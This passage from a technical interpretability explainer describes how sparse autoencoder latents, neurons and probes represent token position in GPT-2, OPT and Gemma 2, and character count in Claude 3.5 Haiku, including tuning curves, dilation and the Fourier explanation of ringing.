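The evidence for this explanation is direct because, at the input of GPT-2, the activations for the same token at positions 50 and 500 differ only by $p_{500} - p_{50}$. Any change in a latent's activation must therefore come from the position vector. This argument doesn't hold in deeper layers, where a longer context also changes the rest of the activation.

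Chughtai and Lau suggest that a little further training on longer texts might repair the dictionary, but they did not try it. They also say that dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, do not seem to have the problem. This must be true at the input, where a token has the same activation at every position in a rotary model. For later layers it is an empirical claim, and they give no measurements. They caution that the result may not be very important in practice, since modern models rarely use learned absolute positions.

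A related failure occurs when researchers apply a dictionary to the wrong layer. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small left 14% of the variance unexplained at its own layer. Applied unchanged to the same text, it left 47% unexplained at layer 6 and 138% at layer 10, where it did worse than always predicting the average activation.

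Several of the latents that misfired depend on position. At layer 8, one fires on 6 to 38% of the tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. At layer 6, it fires on all of those early tokens. Another fires on 9 to 22% of late tokens at layer 8 and on 99 to 100% of the tokens beyond position 40 at layer 4. The tokens were ordinary, such as "the" and commas. This experiment changed the layer but not the length of the text, so it does not replicate the failure beyond position 128. It suggests that the thresholds of position latents are sensitive to shifts in the activations more generally.

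### What the labels leave out

Chughtai and Lau attribute the small number of positional latents to the sparsity penalty and predict that the number will vary predictably with dictionary size. If so, the position table would be a good test case for feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Their note covers only one dictionary size, so it doesn't test the prediction.

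They also raise an objection to their own result. Each positional latent is easy to label accurately, for example as "active from position 60 to 68", but a list of 50 such labels omits how the decoder vectors lie relative to one another. They don't think printing the whole decoder matrix would be an explanation either. They see the same problem in latents that other researchers found for circular quantities such as the days of the week.

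The failure beyond position 128 partly supports this objection. The overlaps between the labels show the order of the latents' ranges, but they don't suggest that a latent for positions 60 to 68 might fire again hundreds of tokens later. A reader who knew that the position vectors form a helix would at least expect a wave that rises and falls to rise again. However, the helix alone would not have shown where the latents' thresholds lie or which positions share a latent. The three-direction fit is also worst over the 128 positions the dictionary was trained on. About 100 of them fall in the irregular beginning of the curve, so the latents mainly describe that part.

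Chughtai and Lau call their work an informal research note. It came out of a few days in a training programme and covers one dictionary with one training length. No one seems to have repeated the full enumeration on another dictionary. Later studies confirm the helix, the large number of token latents at layer 0 and the sensitivity of position latents to unfamiliar activations, but they don't check the count of 50 or the near-complete separation.

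The input is also the easiest place to separate token from position, because the two have only been added together, and a sparse autoencoder can in principle split that sum. Chughtai and Lau expect the separation to break down in later layers, where attention mixes token and position. Those layers also contain other kinds of position-related units, including the dense latents described in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). These latents are active on a large share of tokens and track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence.

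## Position latents deeper in the network

After the first layer, attention heads and MLPs have added their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can no longer check every possible input the way Chughtai and Lau did. They have to run the model on sample text and look for units whose activation depends on position.

### Position neurons in the first layers

MLP neurons are part of the language model, but each one works much like the encoder of a latent. A neuron can therefore respond to position with a bump, a ramp or a periodic pattern, for the same geometric reasons. Since no sparse dictionary is involved, position neurons show how the model's own computation divides up the text.

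Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Meta's OPT models, which add learned position vectors as GPT-2 does. They ran the models on texts of $T = 2048$ tokens and measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is its average over all positions. The score is 0 for a neuron that is equally active at every position, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for one that is always active at half of the positions and never at the others. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active within one range and never outside it reaches this threshold only if the range spans at least 18 positions,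 so the method misses very narrow responses.

In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, ten neurons in the second layer together cover all positions. Each is active in certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. The neurons have similar patterns of ranges, shifted along the text, and none of the ten is redundant. They resemble the periodic latents that a winding curve can produce. Luo and Love found no periodic pattern in the similarity of this model's position vectors, but their measure combines all directions, whereas a neuron responds to only one.

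Periodic position neurons are common only in the smaller OPT models. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have none, and their position neurons mostly distinguish broad regions, such as early from late. Positional patterns also weaken after roughly the first third of the layers. When Voita and colleagues trained the small model themselves, periodic neurons appeared between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches.

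They also trained a version with no position encoding, and it still developed position neurons, though not periodic ones. Attention can supply the position signal, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over the $t$ tokens so far gives the first token a weight of $1/t$, which shrinks as the text goes on.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) applied the same measure to Stanford's replications of GPT-2 small and medium, each trained from five random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the models of the same size trained from other seeds. Some of these neurons respond to absolute position rather than to the token or its context. These position neurons have a variety of patterns and are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.

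Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the model could have stored the same information in its position table. Such neurons recur across random starting points, which suggests that training favours them but does not show that they form a complete tiling in GPT-2, as the ten neurons do in OPT.

### The averaged position component

Fewer position neurons in later layers need not mean that the position signal has gone. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured that signal directly by averaging. They split the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

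$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the overall mean. The position component $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder, $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$, is the part that depends on the particular combination of text and position.

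With 6,400 texts, the position components of GPT-2 form a continuous curve, often a spiral, at successive layers. Later in the network, the layers themselves must produce most of this curve, because the average length of the activation vectors grows more than a hundredfold through GPT-2 and the activations before and after the first layer are nearly perpendicular. The residual stream could still carry part of the curve forward from the helix in the input. In the last few layers, the curve may collapse into fewer dimensions.

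The following values are averages over layers, measured on web text. The number of dimensions is an estimate of how many directions stand out from the noise. Relative size compares the position component with the activations after subtracting $\mu$.

| Model | Dimensions of the position component | Relative size | Similarity between position and context components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
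| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, yet its activations contain a position component. This component is much smaller than GPT-2's, so there is less benefit to representing it with latents in a sparse dictionary. The first token can skew the size measured for GPT-2, because its activation vector is far longer than the others at most layers.

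When Song and Zhong ran models on random tokens, the curve kept its smooth, low-dimensional structure, so words that tend to occur at particular positions do not fully explain it. Training data still matter, since in a small transformer trained only on addition problems, the similarities between position components were fractured instead of smooth.

Attention heads seem to use the curve. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the attention score is highest for the current token at over 80% of positions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby tokens also score highly, which favours attention to recent text.

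Because the position and context components in GPT-2 have low similarity, a latent could still, in principle, respond to position without responding to the topic of the text. But a dictionary is trained on individual activations, which include the remainder term, rather than on averages. A smooth curve of means is therefore compatible with latents that tile it, follow it only roughly, or mix position and content.

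### Ramps at layer 8 of GPT-2

The latents themselves look different from those at the input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8 of 12, using passages of 64 tokens. They then examined by hand the densest latents, those active on the largest share of tokens, in autoencoders of different sizes and training set-ups. The three densest were always the same:

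| Latent | Share of tokens on which it is active | Response to position |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the context | About 40% | Activates more and more as the text goes on |
| Earlier in the context | About 35% | Activates more and more towards the start, excluding the first token |
| First token | About 30% | Strong, nearly constant activation on the first token, weak activation on some others |

The later-in-context latent activates more and more strongly up to the end of the passage, unlike a tile, whose receptive field ends. The earlier-in-context latent activates less and less strongly over the passage. Because their activation changes gradually, each latent can distinguish many positions. The layer 8 latent from the previous section, which fires almost only in the first 40 positions, is similar.

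The first-token latent detects a single position, where its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Only 1 in 64 tokens is a first token, so nearly all of the latent's activations occur elsewhere, but these are much weaker and follow no clear pattern. Gao and colleagues conjecture that they are interference. The latent needs no overlapping neighbours because the first token lies apart from the curve. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual stream vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens.

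The ramps may be partly due to the short passages. On the circle used earlier, where position completes a turn every 400 tokens, 64 positions cover an arc of 58°. That arc departs from a straight line by at most 12% of the radius, so a ramp is enough to follow it approximately. GPT-2's real curve is less regular, especially near the start, so this is only a rough guide.

Searching among the densest latents also favoured ramps. A latent that responded to five neighbouring positions would be active on at most 8% of the tokens in these passages, too few to rank among the densest, so the search could have missed dozens of tiles at layer 8.

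### Latents that matter for reconstruction but not for the output

Dictionaries can learn more positional latents from longer passages. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small with passages of 1,024 tokens. They wanted to distinguish latents that affect the model's predictions from those a dictionary learns only because they help reproduce activations.

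Braun and colleagues compared standard dictionary training at layer 6 with an alternative, here called downstream training. Downstream training feeds the dictionary's output back into the model and penalises changes in the final predictions and in later layers' activations, but not the reconstruction error at layer 6 itself. Both methods keep a sparsity penalty. The two dictionaries damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts, but the standard one had 26,000 live latents, with about 69 active per token, while the downstream one had 15,000, with about 37.

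They then arranged the latents of both dictionaries on a two-dimensional map that places latents with similar decoder vectors close together. One region held 91 latents from the standard dictionary and 18 from the downstream-trained one. Many appeared to be either positional latents for late parts of the context or latents that activate on miscellaneous tokens only in those parts. The second kind would combine position with token identity, as Chughtai and Lau expected in deeper layers.

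Part of the fivefold gap arises because the standard dictionary has more live latents. The region holds 0.35% of them, compared with 0.12% of the other dictionary's, so the gap relative to size is about threefold. Braun and colleagues suggest that downstream training may yield fewer positional latents, but they caution that such latents could lie elsewhere on the map. The labels come from reading examples, without tuning curves, so the latents could be either ramps or tiles.

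If the gap held across the whole dictionary, it would mean the later layers need position less precisely than the activations encode it. Reconstruction training rewards accuracy in proportion to how much a signal varies, whether or not later layers use it, and the positional signal in GPT-2 varies a lot. Some positional latents would then describe the activations accurately while having little effect on the model's predictions.

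Braun and colleagues demonstrated such a case at layer 10, where one region of the map held 593 latents from the standard dictionary and 2 from the downstream-trained one. These latents pointed away from the direction in which activations vary most, which is almost exactly the direction that sets the first token apart. When the researchers replaced the component along this direction with values from other texts at all positions after the first, the model's predictions hardly changed, and changed less than for any other of the 30 leading directions. They report no such test for the late-context latents at layer 6, so the explanation remains a hypothesis there.

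Downstream training kept some information about the structure of the text. In another region at layer 6, it produced 48 latents, compared with 2 in the standard dictionary, and most of the 48 responded to the marker that separates documents.

### Dense position latents in Gemma 2

The clearest evidence from a newer model comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, in which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To find the dense latents that track position, they took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and projected each activation onto the latent's decoder vector. They compared the projection with the token's distance from the start of the input, the last newline and the last full stop. The newline and full stop stand in for the start of a paragraph and of a sentence.

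A latent counted as position-tracking if its Spearman rank correlation with position was above 0.4 or below −0.4. This correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The test finds ramps but misses almost all tiles, because the activation of a tile in the middle of the passage rises over one half and falls over the other, so its correlation with position is close to zero. The density threshold also excludes narrow tiles, since a latent active on more than 10% of tokens must cover over 100 of the 1,024 positions.

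Latents that track distance from the start of the input occur throughout the model, but those that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent only before layer 10. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because full stops and newlines often occur together. However, one paragraph latent did not react to newlines that the researchers inserted purely as formatting, so it seems to track actual paragraphs.

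Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding, so its layers must compute the distance from the start of the input. The researchers suggest that this signal is dense because position is always relevant. For example, predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence the model is.

Dense latents could also be an artifact of dictionary training. Gao and colleagues noticed that some dense latents, including the first-token latent, have a partner with a nearly opposite decoder vector, and suspected an optimisation failure. In Gemma 2, most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues interpret each pair as representing a line, with one latent for each direction.

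The researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of other latents had no such effect. The dense signal therefore comes from the model's activations. However, the experiment covered all dense latents together, and the researchers could explain fewer than half of them, so it doesn't establish the role of the position latents in particular.

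### Which forms appear at which depth

The studies used different models and search methods, and these limit what each could find:

| Depth | Form of the response to position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input of GPT-2 small | Overlapping bumps | Latents, from a full enumeration of inputs |
| Second layer of OPT 125M | Periodic ranges that jointly cover all positions | Neurons |
| Layers 0 to 2 of GPT-2 | Various patterns | Neurons that recur across training runs |
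| Layer 6 of GPT-2 small | Late-context latents of unknown shape | Latents in one region of a map |
| Layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Two ramps and a first-token detector | The densest latents of several dictionaries |
| All layers of Gemma 2 2B | Ramps from the start of the input | Dense latents, by rank correlation |

Ramps are well established in deeper layers, but the evidence for latents that tile token position is limited to the input. This is partly because researchers selected latents by density or rank correlation, which misses narrow bumps. Chughtai and Lau's positional score would avoid this problem because it would detect bumps as readily as ramps. At a deeper layer, the score would average over sampled texts instead of the whole vocabulary.

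## Character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues searched for character-count latents by tuning curve instead of by density or rank correlation, computing a curve for each of the 10 million latents in a dictionary. They found ten latents in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose receptive fields overlap and together cover lines of up to 150 characters.

### The line-breaking task

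Text with a fixed line width is common in language models' training data, for example in source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. To predict the newlines in such text, a model has to estimate the line width, count the characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Even tiny models can do this when they have enough context. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that grouped the predictions of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, by the skill they require. Predicting newlines in text with a fixed line width was among the top 400 groups.

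The running example is a three-line prompt about a choice of metals. The first two lines contain 49 and 47 characters, and the third stops at 42 characters, after "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring the third line to 51 characters, over the intended width of 50, so a newline should come first. In a second version, the atomic number is 50, and "tin" fits because the line would end at 46 characters.

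The prompt is consistent with any line width from 49 to 52 characters. The first line shows that 49 characters fit and that 53 do not, because the next word, "the", was moved to the following line. "Aluminum" would fit at a width of 51 or 52, and Claude gives the newline a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such limits.

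The systematic measurements used varied prose with its original newlines removed and new ones inserted at the last word boundary within a fixed width. The 28 widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to all of them and placed newlines correctly with high probability by the third line. Some errors are unavoidable, because the model may predict a shorter or longer next word than the one in the text.

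### From one prediction to ten latents

The dictionary is a weakly causal crosscoder rather than a plain autoencoder or a transcoder. Each latent reads from a single layer, so it has only one tuning curve, even though it helps reconstruct several layers. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found this design promising for tracing how latents influence one another.

Before using the dictionary, Gurnee and colleagues tried to find the mechanism with supervised probes, which are simple models that predict a chosen quantity from activations, and by swapping activations between inputs. This went badly because they did not yet know that they had to distinguish character count from line width, and some of their probes targeted a mixture of token position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly.

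The researchers started by using the dictionary to draw an attribution graph for the newline in the aluminum prompt. Attribution graphs show how latents raise or lower one another's activation, leading to a particular prediction. Two latents were active on the word "called", one for character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65.

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that seemed related to newlines and wrapped text, but they could not tell from such passages how the latents differed.

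For a latent that responds to character count, the top examples are passages of ordinary text with the activation on unrelated words. The words share a distance from the last newline, but a reader would have to count characters to notice. Top examples also come from near the peak of the tuning curve, so they don't show where the receptive field ends or which latent responds beyond that point.

Researchers know the character count of every token in the synthetic texts, so they can compute tuning curves directly. Gurnee and colleagues looked for latents with smooth tuning curves and mean activation that varied strongly between counts, and found ten. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for either criterion, so the number ten depends partly on judgement.

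Variance is a better criterion than the positional score that Chughtai and Lau used for GPT-2, because it is zero for a latent that is equally active at every count. However, a search for large variance would find wide latents much more easily than narrow ones. If a tuning curve is 1 within the receptive field and 0 elsewhere, and the field covers a share $p$ of the counts, the variance between counts is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.16 for a latent that covers 30 of 150 counts but only 0.02 for one that covers three.

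### Tuning curves and dilation

Each tuning curve rises and falls smoothly and overlaps the next, so two of the ten latents are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues describe the joint profile of neighbouring latents as sinusoidal, which fits the waves that a winding curve produces.

The receptive fields widen as the count rises, which Gurnee and colleagues call dilation. Two latents are active at each of 150 counts, so the widths of the ten fields must add up to about 300 counts, an average of 30 each. The two latents active on "called" have fields about 20 counts wide, so some of the others must be wider than 30.

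Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to classify tokens by character count, with one output for each count from 1 to 150. The probes' responses also widened at larger counts, even though their outputs had no sparsity penalty, so the penalty is not the only cause of dilation.

Several causes could contribute. The model builds up the count from token lengths, so its errors may accumulate along the line. Large counts are also rarer than small ones, because only long lines reach them. Errors at large counts therefore add less to the training loss of both the language model and the dictionary. The study does not separate these explanations.

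At the largest character counts, the tuning curves cannot distinguish a response to the count from a response to a long line or to the approaching end of the line. In the synthetic texts, a count of 20 occurs at 27 of the 28 line widths, but a count of 140 occurs only at widths of 140, 145 and 150, so a token at count 140 is always within ten characters of the limit.

### Latents for related quantities

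The same approach turned up other families of latents for quantities that matter in formatted text.

Newline tokens have their own latents, which respond to line width, the number of characters since the previous newline. Their ranges overlap like those of the character-count latents. For example, one newline latent responds when the line that has just ended was 40 to 60 characters long. The researchers had not expected the model to represent line width only on newline tokens, which was one reason their early probes failed. Attention heads later compare the width on the newline with the count on the current token. How the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines is an open question. It could use the longest one or an average that favours recent lines.

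**Token length.** At layer 0, some latents respond to the number of characters in a token, roughly dividing tokens into short, medium and long words. The categories overlap, so a token can activate both the medium and the long latent, and some common tokens activate none of the length latents. Gurnee and colleagues suspect absorption, where a latent for one particular token also carries a more general property of that token. If the decoder vector of a common word's latent already includes the word's length, the dictionary can use one fewer active latent by leaving the general length latent off. Someone who read token lengths only from the general latents would miss these words, although the model may still represent their length.

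Another family of latents responds to the number of characters left when a line broke, which helps predict the first word of the next line. If the line width is 50 and the line ended at 42, eight characters were free. A space and a seven-letter word would have fit, so the next word should have at least eight letters, as "aluminum" does. On a quick look at examples, these would seem to be generic newline latents.

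The researchers generated 20 Markdown tables, in which vertical bars separate the cells. They found latents that are active on the bars in particular rows or columns. On larger tables, probes for the row and column number showed patterns like those for character count, including ringing.

Tiling in Claude is thus not limited to character count, although Gurnee and colleagues studied the other families in much less detail. They suggest that the representations may be so crisp because the model does the line-breaking task so well. Other continuous variables may have less regular latents.

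### Dictionaries of different sizes

The ten latents could be specific to the dictionary they came from. On the ten-latent circle discussed earlier, rotating all the encoder and decoder vectors together by 10° would leave the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine where the receptive fields begin. A larger dictionary might also divide the curve among more latents, each covering a smaller range.

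Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening, and much the same pattern of similarities between decoder vectors. They therefore call this set of latents "in some sense *canonical*". They hypothesize that the start of the line acts as an anchor. Unlike a circle, a line has a fixed first character, so the first receptive field has to begin there. Its width largely determines the position of the next one, and so on along the line. They did not test this hypothesis, for instance by training a dictionary on a variable with no fixed starting point.

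The result is relevant to the worry of Michaud and colleagues that a growing dictionary might spend most of its new latents on a few common curves. In their mathematical model, if the loss on a curve keeps falling slowly as latents accumulate ($\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$), the number of latents on the most common curve grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. It also grows in the harmless case, in proportion to

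$$N^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would place about seven times as many latents on the curve. Character count should be one of the first variables to show this growth, because the model represents it on a large share of tokens. Receptive fields that stay the same across dictionary sizes do not fit either case. They suggest that the loss on this curve stops falling after a small number of latents instead of following the power law that the mathematical model assumes.

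In the simulations by Michaud and colleagues with vectors of varying length, the loss also levelled off early, at about two latents per dimension. The character-count curve lies mostly in six dimensions, so the same solution would have about twelve latents, close to the ten in Claude. However, up to six of the twelve would be active at once, and they would not have a single bump each, whereas in Claude only two or three neighbouring latents are active at once.

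They also said they did not know how a dictionary would treat a curve that ripples through many dimensions, as the character-count curve does. The evidence from Claude suggests that a dictionary can tile such a curve without making the tiles ever finer.

The comparison has some limits:

- The search criteria favour broad, smooth tuning curves. If a larger dictionary contained additional latents with very narrow receptive fields, the search might miss them.
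- The model's own estimate of the count is noisy. The probes had a typical error of about five characters, so even a latent that covered only a tiny piece of the curve would have a tuning curve several characters wide when plotted against the true count. The width of a tuning curve is therefore an unreliable sign of very fine tiling, and the number of latents is a better one.
- The three dictionaries are all crosscoders. Bhalla and colleagues compared five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the type affects the shape of the receptive fields for days of the week. For some types the boundaries between fields depend on the angle of the activation vector, and for others they are straight cuts through the space.

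Bhalla and colleagues also argue that several equally valid tilings can describe the same curve, which would explain why dictionaries with different random starting points often learn different latents. They offer this to explain earlier results and did not test it on character count. The two positions are compatible if the anchor hypothesis is right, because days of the week form a cycle with no natural starting point. But the curve for years also has two ends, and some of its latents are periodic. An anchored end may make a tiling more stable without guaranteeing that it is simple.

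### Splitting by line width

Gurnee and colleagues also found latents that share a range of counts but differ in how they respond to line width. Their example consists of three latents, all active at counts of about 20 to 45. The following table applies the description of each one to a token at count 35 in a narrow and in a wide document:

| Latent | Preference | Count 35, width 40 | Count 35, width 120 |
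|---|---|---|---|
| a | None, active at all line widths | Active | Active |
| b | Long lines | Weak or off | Active |
| c | Near the end of the line | Active | Weak or off |

A tuning curve for character count averages over all line widths, so it would give the three latents similar ranges and hide what distinguishes them. The researchers had to plot the activations for each line width separately to see the difference.

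This splitting leaves part of the concern about larger dictionaries unresolved. The receptive fields did not become narrower, but a dictionary can also add latents by combining the count with a second variable. If ten latents cover the count and each split into three, the same curve would use thirty. Further variables, such as document type, could multiply the number again. Gurnee and colleagues show one example of the splitting but do not report how many latents are affected or whether larger dictionaries split more.

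The split may not be a fault of the dictionary, however. A latent that is active near the end of a line could reflect a real interaction between count and width, since the model has to track how close the limit is. The activations would then form a surface that varies with both, which takes more latents to cover than a single curve. Alternatively, the dictionary could be splitting one signal because two variables happen to occur together. To tell which is true, researchers would have to check whether the activations for a given count differ between widths in a way that later layers use.

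The comparison is good evidence that the problem of finer tiling along the count does not arise over the range of sizes the researchers tried, and they claim only that it does not occur "in this setting". Michaud and colleagues' estimates concern whole dictionaries, and one well-behaved curve cannot show that all common curves behave the same way.

### The comparison with place cells

Gurnee and colleagues describe the latents as "quite analogous" to place cells, specifically those on a one-dimensional track. The main similarity is that both have localised, overlapping receptive fields. They draw a similar parallel to curve detectors in vision models, which each respond to a range of orientations.

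Besides resembling place cells, the character-count latents show dilation, meaning their fields widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues relate this to the way brains represent numbers, with broader responses to larger numbers.

Unlike a latent, a place cell is a physical part of the brain, and researchers record its activity directly. The latents belong to a separate network, whose sparsity penalty alone can produce localised receptive fields when the underlying representation is a smooth curve, as the ten-latent circle shows. Localised latents therefore do not show that Claude itself divides the line into ranges.

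Another difference is that an animal running along a track passes through every point, while Claude's character count jumps by a whole token at a time. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so a receptive field 20 characters wide contains only four or five tokens, and a long word can skip much of it.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute another difference to the limited space in the residual stream. Their ten decoder vectors share a few dimensions, and the vectors of latents with distant ranges are not perpendicular. Some point in partly opposite directions. Two cells, by contrast, can be active independently without this overlap, although a population's activity can also lie in a space of few dimensions. The researchers say that the analogies "are not perfect" and present them as a reason for neuroscientists and interpretability researchers to work together more closely.

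Parts of the language model itself would make a fairer comparison with place cells than dictionary latents do. One example is the ten neurons in the smallest OPT model that jointly cover all token positions. For character count, the closest match is the attention heads in Claude's first layer. One head attends only to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over several recent tokens. Other heads make this switch at different distances from the newline, so together they cover different parts of the line. The heads divide up the line of text this way before any dictionary is trained, but each head's output lies along a nearly straight line and lacks the bump-shaped response of a place cell.

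## The character-count curve recovered by principal component analysis

The output of each attention head in Claude's first layer lies nearly on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is a curve, which the heads of the next layer refine. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from the combined output of five first-layer heads with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raised R² to 0.97. The heads add their combined output to the residual stream, where averaging and principal component analysis recover the curve without a sparse dictionary.

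### Six directions for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 2 (counting from 0) on their synthetic texts. They averaged it over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. The first six principal components of these vectors explain 95% of their variance, and the count subspace is the span of these components.

The averages resemble a helix along the first three components and form a more complicated twist along the next three. The counts appear in order along the curve, although its last stretch, like the tuning curves at large counts, may partly reflect long lines or the approaching end of a line.

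The 95% figure applies only to the averages. A single token's activation also varies with the word and its context, so its projection into the subspace usually lies some distance from the curve. Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the projection as the model's confidence in that estimate.

### Why an accurate linear probe does not imply a line

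A simpler test uses linear regression to predict the count as $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the residual stream activation after layer 1, $w$ is a single direction, and $b$ is an offset. This probe reached an R² of 0.985, but that fit alone does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A helix shows why that doesn't follow. Let $t$ run from 0 to $T$ while the point

$$(\cos \omega t,\ \sin \omega t,\ t/T)$$

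makes several complete turns. The third coordinate is proportional to $t$, so regression recovers $t$ perfectly and R² is 1. But the first two coordinates together have a variance of 1, and the third has a variance of only 1/12. The straight direction that gives a perfect prediction holds about 8% of the variance. Regression establishes that some direction rises steadily with the count. It doesn't measure how much of the variation with the count lies in other directions.

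Principal component analysis measures how close the averages are to a line. If they had been close, one component would have held nearly all of their variance.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the count lies along a line either. An R² of 0.985 leaves 1.5% of the variance in the count unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error of four or five characters, depending on how often each count occurs in the text. The 150 logistic probes, which don't assume a line, also have a typical error of about five. Gurnee and colleagues started the project with one-dimensional regression probes and list this among the reasons their first attempts went badly.

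### Logistic probes and latents on the same curve

Each logistic probe scores one count by taking the dot product of its weight vector with a token's activation. Training the probes requires the true counts but no averaging or principal component analysis.

Six principal components explain 82% of the variance of the 150 weight vectors, compared with 95% for the averaged activations. The lower share is unsurprising because a classifier's weights depend on both the averages and the noise around them, so the weight vectors need not trace the same curve as the averages.

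Each probe responds most strongly to its own count. Its response falls off on both sides and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average response of every probe at every count, and the rise appears as two faint bands on each side of the main one.

The curve rebuilt from the ten character-count latents alone closely follows the original in the count subspace, apart from mild kinks near the decoder vectors. With two or three latents active at a time, ten decoder vectors are enough to place 150 averages.

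The dictionary's training used no character counts, so this agreement is good evidence that the averaging did not create the curve. The evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers chose the ten latents for their smooth tuning curves. Still, the rebuilt curve would not have matched the original if other latents had carried a large part of the count signal.

### How ringing arises

The cosine similarities between the averaged activations rise and fall in the same way as the probe responses. Similarity is high for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again at still larger distances. The probes' weight vectors and the latents' decoder vectors follow similar patterns. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", a signal-processing term for the ripples around a sharp peak or jump.

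Their explanation starts from a similarity pattern without any ringing. Place $n$ points on a circle and suppose that each should resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all other points. If $f(d)$ is the desired similarity of two points $d$ steps apart, the similarity matrix is

$$X_{ij} = f(i-j)$$

Every row is the same list of numbers, shifted by one place from the row above. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue of a wave that completes $k$ cycles around the circle is the corresponding Fourier coefficient of $f$:

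$$\lambda_k = \sum_d f(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{n}, \qquad f(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k d}{n}$$

The second formula rebuilds the desired similarity from all of the waves. With 150 points, an exact match can take up to 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five largest eigenvalues. For a narrow peak, these belong to the constant term and to the sine and cosine waves with one and two cycles:

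$$f_5(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1\cos\frac{2\pi d}{n} + 2\lambda_2\cos\frac{4\pi d}{n}\right]$$

In the full sum, the fast waves cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the fast waves, the slow ones appear as alternating bands at every distance.

In an example with 150 points, the desired similarity falls linearly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 15. The first three eigenvalues are $\lambda_0 = 15$, $\lambda_1 \approx 14.5$ and $\lambda_2 \approx 13.1$. The table gives the cosine similarities that remain in five dimensions and in nine, which add waves with three and four cycles.

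| Distance between points | Desired similarity | In five dimensions | In nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

In five dimensions, the peak is much wider than desired. The similarity is negative at distances of about 31 to 60 and positive again on the far side of the circle. Nine dimensions give a narrower peak and more bands, although each band is weaker in this example.

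The bands can also be described in terms of latents. With enough dimensions, the decoder vectors of latents with distant receptive fields could all be perpendicular, but ten vectors cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, and the resulting interference appears as the bands.

In the example, five dimensions hold less than half of the total variance of the 150 ideal vectors, whereas in Claude six dimensions hold 95% of the variance of the averages. The projection therefore removes little from Claude's activations, so the ringing must already be present in the model's own vectors.

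### Dimensions and resolution

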